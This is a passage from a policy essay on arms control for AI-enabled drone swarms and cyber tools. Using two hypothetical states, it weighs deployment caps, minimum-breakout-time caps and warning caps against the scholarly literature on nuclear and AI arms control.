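Civilian drones lack explosive charges, fuses and radios that withstand jamming. Limiting these parts would not affect photographers or farmers, but it would constrain Maren's army, whose permitted remotely piloted drones use them too. The limit must also cover those drones, or the army could stock up before a breakout. It would cap the number of charges in service and keep the rest in a sealed store. Nuclear inspectors routinely use seals. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras in place worldwide.

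Inspectors could also check factories. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let inspectors monitor former missile plants for thirteen years. They stood at the gates and could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not go inside the plant. The method relied on the missiles being large, whereas thirty drone charges would fit in a car. Gate checks at a munitions plant could reveal that Maren was arming thousands of drones, but they would miss a workshop arming thirty.

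If a limit on declared filling lines doubled the time needed to arm the drones for fifty swarms, it would add 84 days to the careful schedule and 42 days to the faster one, in which arming overlaps with the trials.

### Trained units

A treaty could ban armies from forming swarm units, or cap the size of swarm exercises. Either limit would barely affect civilian activity. Large exercises take place outdoors and involve instructors, armourers and drivers as well as crews, so the other side has many chances to learn of them.

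Baker and colleagues judge that the usefulness of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A government could choose five trusted engineers to fine-tune a model, but it would have more trouble keeping fifty new units quiet for four months, although secret services in closed societies have kept larger operations secret.

Crews of the permitted remotely piloted drones could retrain quickly, so Toska would also want a low limit on the number of crews. Maren's generals would object that they need those crews for legal operations.

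### The steps that are slow and visible

For software-only fields, such as cyber tools, the one slow step that outsiders can see is the arrival of a capable base model. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding the training run if it is large enough, and anyone can see when a model is published. The remaining steps take days or weeks on a few chips in an ordinary office. Two of Baker and colleagues' methods, built-in chip security and network taps, might allow checks even on small-scale use of a frontier model, because they would show everything a chip runs. Neither is ready, and neither would cover chips that inspectors don't know about.

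For drone swarms, these steps are arming the aircraft, holding realistic trials and training the units. All three are much easier to see at fifty swarms than at one. If limits doubled the time each takes, Maren would need 84 days instead of 42 for its first swarm, and 662 instead of 340 for fifty. In the plan for one swarm, arming and crew training run side by side, so doubling the time for either would delay the swarm by 28 days. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on the charges, which they can count, more than on what the crews already know.

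## Should a domain cap limit latent capacity or only deployed systems?

Limits on charges, trials and units could double the time Maren needs to field a drone swarm. But Toska would have to persuade Maren to open its stores and exercises to inspection, which most treaties don't require.

A deployment cap limits only the systems that armed forces have in service. Maren and Toska's original treaty is one, and it allows everything short of giving a forbidden swarm to the troops. A latency cap also sets a minimum breakout time. For example, the treaty might require both states to stay at least 180 days away from fielding a forbidden force, and limit charges, exercises or crews as far as necessary to keep them there. A warning cap limits only deployed systems, but the governments also keep a joint estimate of each side's breakout time. A short breakout time doesn't break any rule, but if the estimate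 for one side falls suddenly, the other may ask for an explanation or extra inspections.

| | Deployment cap | Latency cap | Warning cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What breaks the treaty | Fielding a forbidden system | Fielding one, or being able to field one too soon | Fielding one |
| What inspectors examine | Units and their weapons | Units, stores, factories, trials and perhaps data centres | Units and agreed signs of preparation |
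| What follows if a better base model appears | Nothing | The limits must tighten | The governments revise the estimate and consult |

No known published work argues for or against a minimum breakout time in a single military field. The relevant arguments come from writing on nuclear disarmament, arms control in general or AI as a whole, and some apply poorly to drone swarms.

### Limiting the weapon and leaving the industry alone

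Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* gives the best historical support for a deployment cap. Between 1868 and 1936, European powers signed agreements on exploding bullets, poison gas, bombs dropped from aircraft, submarines and warships. None of these agreements tried to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. States had no trouble defining a submarine or leaving civilian engines alone, but several of the agreements failed because their rules did not suit the way the weapons worked in war. A submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship, as the law required, was vulnerable even if the ship was lightly armed.

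Lamberth and Scharre think that limits on particular military uses of AI are most likely to succeed when the line is clear, few states need to agree, armies do not yet rely on the weapon, and the weapon is not especially valuable. They doubt that states could "bottle up" AI in general, but think chip controls could restrict the models that need the most computing.

Because a state can change its software after the inspectors leave, they also suggest that states could limit features that are visible and hard to alter, such as size, weight, endurance and payload. States that feared swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all armed small drones, with or without AI. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile because nobody could easily check which missiles carried nuclear warheads.

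For Maren, that would mean giving up the remotely piloted drones that its treaty allows. Armies now value these weapons highly (Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025), so by Lamberth and Scharre's criteria the ban would be hard to achieve. A narrower rule would be easier to evade. The ban on poison gas before the First World War covered only gas released from projectiles, and Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. Under a limit of twenty drones, Maren could fly three groups of twenty side by side and claim they were separate.

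A deployment cap would barely affect civilian industry. A latency cap on airframes would cut Maren's output from a million drones a year to a few thousand, and one on chips would cover even gaming cards. Limits on explosive charges or swarm exercises would avoid most of this harm, so the objection that latency caps hurt civilian industry is much stronger against some caps than others.

### Schelling's nervous world

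A deployment cap leaves both states free to remain a few weeks from having the forbidden weapon. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict and cooperation, thought this would be dangerous in a world without nuclear weapons. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) returns to his 1976 question of what it means to "have" the bomb. He suggested that Switzerland did not really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. Similarly, to say whether a state has nuclear weapons, one would have to give a schedule of how many it could produce and by when.

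Schelling argues that if war looked likely, each disarmed state would start rebuilding its weapons because it would have to assume that the others were about to do the same. The first to finish might use its weapons on the other side's laboratories and stores while it went on building, or threaten to attack unless the other side stopped and let in inspectors or saboteurs. In quieter times, states would keep plans for rapid rearmament on high alert and have targets ready for a first strike. Schelling called this "a nervous world" and thought that a smaller number of weapons, kept safe from surprise attack, would be better than none.

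Schelling was writing only about nuclear weapons, but his argument gives the strongest reason for a latency cap in other fields. Suppose Maren and an equally capable neighbour could each field a first swarm in 42 days. If Maren starts and the neighbour notices after a week, the neighbour has 35 days to persuade Maren to stop. If a treaty had doubled the breakout time to 84 days, the neighbour would have 77. Maren's lead would stay the same, because a neighbour that started a week late would still finish a week late. But both governments would have longer to call off the race before either had a swarm, and less reason to start on a rumour.

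Schelling did not propose lengthening rearmament times. He asked whether reducing the capacity to rearm would help and answered that nobody had worked through the scenarios. He was sure that states could not eliminate that capacity, because enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. His preference for keeping some weapons suggests setting the deployment cap above zero instead. If Maren and its neighbour could each keep ten swarms, an eleventh would not give either much of an advantage, but a first swarm might if neither had any.

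That remedy would probably be less useful for swarms than for nuclear weapons. A few surviving warheads can deter an attack because they would do so much damage, and a few surviving swarms could not threaten anything similar. Their limited damage also makes the danger smaller. Maren could not force a surrender with its first thirty drones, so its neighbour would have less reason to strike before they were ready. The comparison with nuclear weapons becomes closer at fifty swarms.

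### Deterrence without weapons

Other writers have seen the capacity to rearm as a source of stability, an idea known as weaponless deterrence or virtual nuclear arsenals. States would have no assembled weapons but could assemble them within weeks. A state tempted to cheat would know that the others could follow, so any advantage would be short-lived. According to Ford's *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010), the idea dates to the start of the nuclear age, and Jonathan Schell brought it into modern disarmament debates with his 1984 book *The Abolition*. Michael Mazarr took it up in a 1995 article, "Virtual Nuclear Arsenals". In remarks on New Paradigms Forum, Ford makes the more modest claim that deterrence may not always need weapons that already exist.

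If this is right, a latency cap would weaken the deterrence that keeps the peace. In Gan's model of a pause in frontier AI, the follower complies partly because the leader can restart its programme quickly, so a treaty that slowed the restart would weaken the follower's incentive to comply.

But the argument works only if both sides can rearm at about the same speed, and Maren and Toska cannot. Toska would need two years to answer a swarm that Maren could field in weeks, so its promise to retaliate would deter very little. Their treaty could narrow the difference by slowing Maren, or an ally could narrow it by holding equipment ready for Toska.

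Schelling considered the same idea and saw that if former nuclear powers made it known that they would match any rearmament at once, matching it could mean rushing to get a weapon to destroy the enemy's nuclear facilities. *Could Virtual Deterrence Actually Increase the Chances of Nuclear War?*, a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary on Ford's paper, likewise warns that keeping only the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons could make nuclear war more likely and bring it on sooner.

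The disagreement depends largely on whether the means of rearming would survive a first attack. A state with one enrichment plant has a reason to move early because it fears losing the plant. Maren's drone industry would be hard to destroy because it is spread over many factories, but Toska has only a few workshops, which would not be. Software survives best, because a state can keep copies of a model anywhere. Equal latent capacity should therefore be more stable in cyber tools than in swarms, although stability also depends on states knowing whom to retaliate against. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that attackers may be able to conceal cyberattacks and sabotage, which weakens any threat to punish them.

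### Can anyone count a general-purpose technology?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, would reject all three designs. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. One model can prepare a court filing, a scam email and a protein design in one day, and an inspector would find the same inventory during each task. They say the competition depends most on chip hours, model weights, engineers and electricity, none of which suits inspections or ceilings. According to a note at the end of the paper, the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg then edited it.

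The argument is strong against its target, a cap on AI as a whole, but a domain cap can limit weapons hardware instead. Inspectors of a swarm treaty would count armed drones or explosive charges, which are not used for civilian tasks such as preparing court filings. Dodge and Hochberg overstate the difficulty of detecting frontier training, since satellites can find most very large data centres, but they are right that the few chips needed for fine-tuning are hard to find. Their objection holds almost in full for a field made up only of software, where there are no physical weapon parts to count.

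They also argue that China would sign an agreement in order to cheat on it, while American courts would make American companies comply. They cite China's record on trade agreements and Germany's and the Soviet Union's records on arms control. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, extends the case to a century of American experience. In the German case, however, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty and lacked the will to act. A treaty with a longer breakout time or better inspectors would have failed in the same way.

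Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the inputs for advanced AI, including chips, software, cloud access and skilled staff. This is a limit on latent capacity that one side imposes on the other without a treaty, so it requires neither Chinese consent nor inspectors in Beijing. But it faces the same problem they raise against treaties, because officials must still find out where chips go. Their examples of failure include three men charged in Singapore over servers that allegedly went to undeclared destinations, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. They also cite estimates that the West's hold on the scarce inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

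In the Kreps volume, the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more sceptical of such denial. They think that no single power can set the rules for AI, because too many states and firms can build it. They cite DeepSeek, which developed competitive models despite American chip controls. In any case, denial would not slow a state like Maren, which makes its own drones and needs only sixteen chips.

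### What an inspection gives away

All three designs depend on knowing what the other side is doing, and a state may refuse to reveal this even if it intends to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that any deal must be transparent enough to expose cheating without making the inspected state insecure. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it.

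Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had nothing to hide, because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits on arms without inspections. Limits on battleships succeeded because spies could check compliance. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside.

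Coe and Vaynman did not write about AI or breakout time, but their mathematical model shows how the two are connected. One state may arm in secret, and the other watches with its own intelligence services, without inspectors. In each period, secret work has a chance λ of producing the weapon and a chance τ of being caught first. S is the value that the two states save by avoiding an arms race, and G is what the cheat gains by getting the weapon, compared with being caught and punished. If the cost of the work is small enough to ignore, a treaty can hold when

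[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G.

The left side is the chance that the deal ends, either because someone catches the cheat or because the finished weapon becomes known, multiplied by the most that the cheat could lose. The right side is the chance of success multiplied by the gain. Now let the periods become very short, and write T for the average breakout time and D for the average time to detection. The condition becomes

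D ≤ T / (G/S − 1).

If getting the weapon is worth 2.5 times what the states save by avoiding a race, detection must take, on average, no more than two-thirds of the breakout time. Maren's first swarm takes 42 days, so the limit is 28 days. Fifty swarms take 340 days, so the limit is about 227. The text tool passes its test in 15 days, so Toska's intelligence services would have to discover it within ten. The ratio of 2.5 is invented, and the model assumes that everyone learns of a finished weapon at once. That might be true of a swarm, but Maren could keep a finished text tool secret.

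A longer breakout time allows a treaty to survive with slower and less intrusive monitoring, which is an advantage of a latency cap. But inspectors must also check the limits that lengthen breakout time, at munitions stores, training grounds and perhaps data centres. A deployment cap needs fewer inspections initially but faster detection of a breakout. Which cap exposes a state less depends on what inspectors have to see under each.

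In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sort 24 military technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one. If the two look alike, a treaty needs closer monitoring. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If they use it everywhere, inspectors checking one weapon will also see a great deal else.

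| | Used in a narrow field | Used everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements possible with limited access |
| Military version looks civilian | Nuclear technology: states have accepted intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of this table a "dead zone". It explains why Iran could once admit inspectors to its enrichment plants, because the visits revealed little about the rest of its forces, and why a similar visit to a data centre would be much harder to accept. The pattern is suggestive, but drones and cyber weapons are also new and useful, and that might have prevented agreements anyway.

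Vaynman and Volpe treat the speed of conversion as one sign of whether outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. The longer a state needs to turn civilian equipment into a weapon, the longer others have to notice. A latency cap would thus make swarms easier to distinguish, and if it limited parts that have no other use, it could do so without opening Maren's whole economy to inspection. Inspectors in a sealed store of drone charges would learn how many charges Maren has, whereas inspectors in a data centre might learn about its intelligence work, its companies' secrets and its other weapons.

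In the Kreps volume, Vaynman and Volpe apply their theory to AI and reach a bleaker conclusion. They place AI in the dead zone and expect it to push other weapons there too. They say an army could, with small changes, turn a network of farm-monitoring drones into swarms for reconnaissance or attack, and that AI could shorten such conversions from months to hours. Conversion within hours seems plausible for the software, and for reconnaissance, which needs no weapons. It is much less plausible for an armed swarm, which needs explosive charges, trials and trained crews. Measured cases of military adoption have so far taken months.

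They still propose "AI cartels", in which the leading states and companies would agree to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance by running it on separate hardware or adding markers that civilian models lack. Policy has created such distinctions before. In the 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles stood at similar launch sites, but by the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos on remote ranges while the space rockets remained above ground. A marker would not stop Maren from loading unmarked software on the day it broke out, but in peacetime an armed drone without the marker would be evidence of a breach, which would help inspectors under any of the three designs.

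### Breakout time as a warning

A warning cap is meant to provide some of the benefit of a latency cap with less intrusion. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes the best case for this kind of bargain, though for frontier AI. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines the United States and China declaring large training runs in advance and letting a joint body monitor them. Both would gain some protection against surprise and could keep developing AI without accepting a limit on what their models can do. He considers this a weaker bargain than a cap but easier to reach.

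Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reach a similar position from the technical side in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They doubt that the time is right for limits on AI and recommend looking at confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they used neutron detectors to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from a permitted one that looked the same outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement for an AI model. For Maren's swarms, however, inspectors can weigh and count the charges, and an estimate of breakout time could rest mainly on such measurements.

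Daley acknowledges that a leading state would refuse if it expected its lead in AI to bring lasting superiority, because it would lose by giving warning. Drone swarms probably do not offer lasting superiority, which makes the bargain easier. But Maren would still give Toska more than it got, because Maren has little need for warning about a rival that is two years from its first swarm. Toska would have to offer something else in return. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the state that gives up arming receives a better settlement of the dispute. Toska might win Maren's agreement to a warning cap in the same way, perhaps with a smaller concession.

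Daley also describes a cycle that could gradually weaken the bargain. A state that fears spying restricts the data it hands over. The other side becomes less certain and asks for more data, which makes the first state more afraid. Better AI makes the problem worse because analysts can use it to infer things from stored reports that nobody meant to reveal. Daley wants technical safeguards that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, but admits that they may not work against a determined state.

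Even with good data, Maren and Toska would have to make a political choice about how far an estimate may fall before it counts as a warning. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. Daley observes that neither figure came from a seismologist. An estimate of "between five weeks and five months" would reflect the uncertainty, but it would not settle an argument between two frightened governments.

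The warning also has to come early enough. A system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model provides, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning". A warning cap therefore suits fields where preparation is slow and visible.

### A software-only field

Suppose the two states ban their armed forces from holding any AI that passes an agreed test of its ability to find software flaws. A cap on latent capacity and a cap on deployed systems alone would both fail early.

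Under a deployment cap, inspectors would be looking for a model file, which Maren's cyber unit could delete before a visit and restore the next day. The unit would also have a good reason to keep the model, because it finds flaws in Maren's own networks so that engineers can fix them. The treaty would have to permit this defensive use and forbid offensive use, but an inspector could not tell from the file which one the unit intended. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could continuously monitor military software for changes, but they warn that a routine update just before a conflict might then look like a violation. Maren could also avoid the monitors by running the model on a civilian contractor's computers.

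A latency cap would fail even if no state cheated. A few months after the best closed model passes the test, an open-weight model would probably pass it too, and every state's breakout time would fall to days. If the minimum were 180 days, Maren and Toska would both be in breach, though neither had done anything. To prevent this, they would have had to stop a company in a third country from publishing the model. To reverse it, they would have to take away the few chips needed to run the model. Most governments would consider either step too extreme for a rule about one kind of military software.

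Under a warning cap, the estimate would fall close to zero for every state and stay there. Toska could not use it to judge whether Maren was planning an attack, because it would be just as low for a peaceful neighbour.

It would be more useful for states to watch the technology than to watch their rivals. When Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, it gave access to selected defenders first. Dodge and Hochberg object that this only delayed the capability and did not contain it. But a delay is still useful to states that cannot lengthen anyone's breakout time, because it gives them time to repair their software. They can do that without inspections and would hardly need a treaty.

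### A drone-swarm field

In the swarm treaty, a deployment cap would let inspectors confirm that neither army had a forbidden swarm, though checking the software would take some effort. The cap would probably hold through years of ordinary relations and then fail in a crisis. Maren, having broken no rule, would then be 42 days from its first swarm, or 32 if its army had legally bought thousands of remotely piloted drones and trained crews for them. The treaty would help Toska least in the weeks when Toska needed it most, the same problem as in Schelling's nervous world, on a smaller scale.

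States negotiating a latency cap would first have trouble agreeing on a number. Suppose the minimum breakout time is again 180 days. If the forbidden force is fifty swarms, Maren already meets the minimum, since it needs 340 days, or 214 if it has completed its trials in advance. If the forbidden force is one swarm, Maren cannot meet it even with limits that double the time for arming, trials and training, which would raise its breakout time only to 84 days. The negotiators would have to choose a force between these sizes, and then argue about how many failed trials Maren's generals would tolerate, because that also affects breakout time.

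The obligation would also fall almost entirely on Maren. Toska is two years from its first swarm and could sign without changing anything, while Maren would have to seal its charges and limit its exercises. Maren might agree in exchange for concessions elsewhere, or if it faced a second rival, as capable as itself, that would accept the same limits. The ABM Treaty did limit the slowest component of a forbidden system, but it bound two powers of similar strength.

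If they agreed, the cap would stay useful longer than a cap on software, because the slow steps are physical. It would still need revising, because Maren could build a second filling line or find a way to train crews in simulators in half the time.

A warning cap fits this field best. Toska could watch for movements of charges from sealed stores, outdoor trials with radio jamming, and the formation of new units. None of these proves that Maren has decided to break out, but several at once would be hard to explain any other way. The cap's weakness is that the breakout estimate can also change for other reasons. The better recognition model published abroad took Maren's figure from 56 days to 42. A cautious government in Toska would respond by buying jammers, but a frightened one might justify bombing the workshops by saying that Maren was two weeks closer to a swarm, much as Israel and the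 United States justified their strikes in 2025 by how close Iran had come to a weapon.

Toska and Maren could reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand on the responses allowed if the estimate falls. If it fell below 50 days, for instance, Toska might receive an extra visit to the charge stores and the right to import more jammers, neither of which would threaten Maren. They could also leave software out of the estimate and track only the charges, trials and units, so that a new model published abroad would not cause alarm. The estimate would then understate how quickly Maren could act with better software, and Toska would have to allow for that in its plans.
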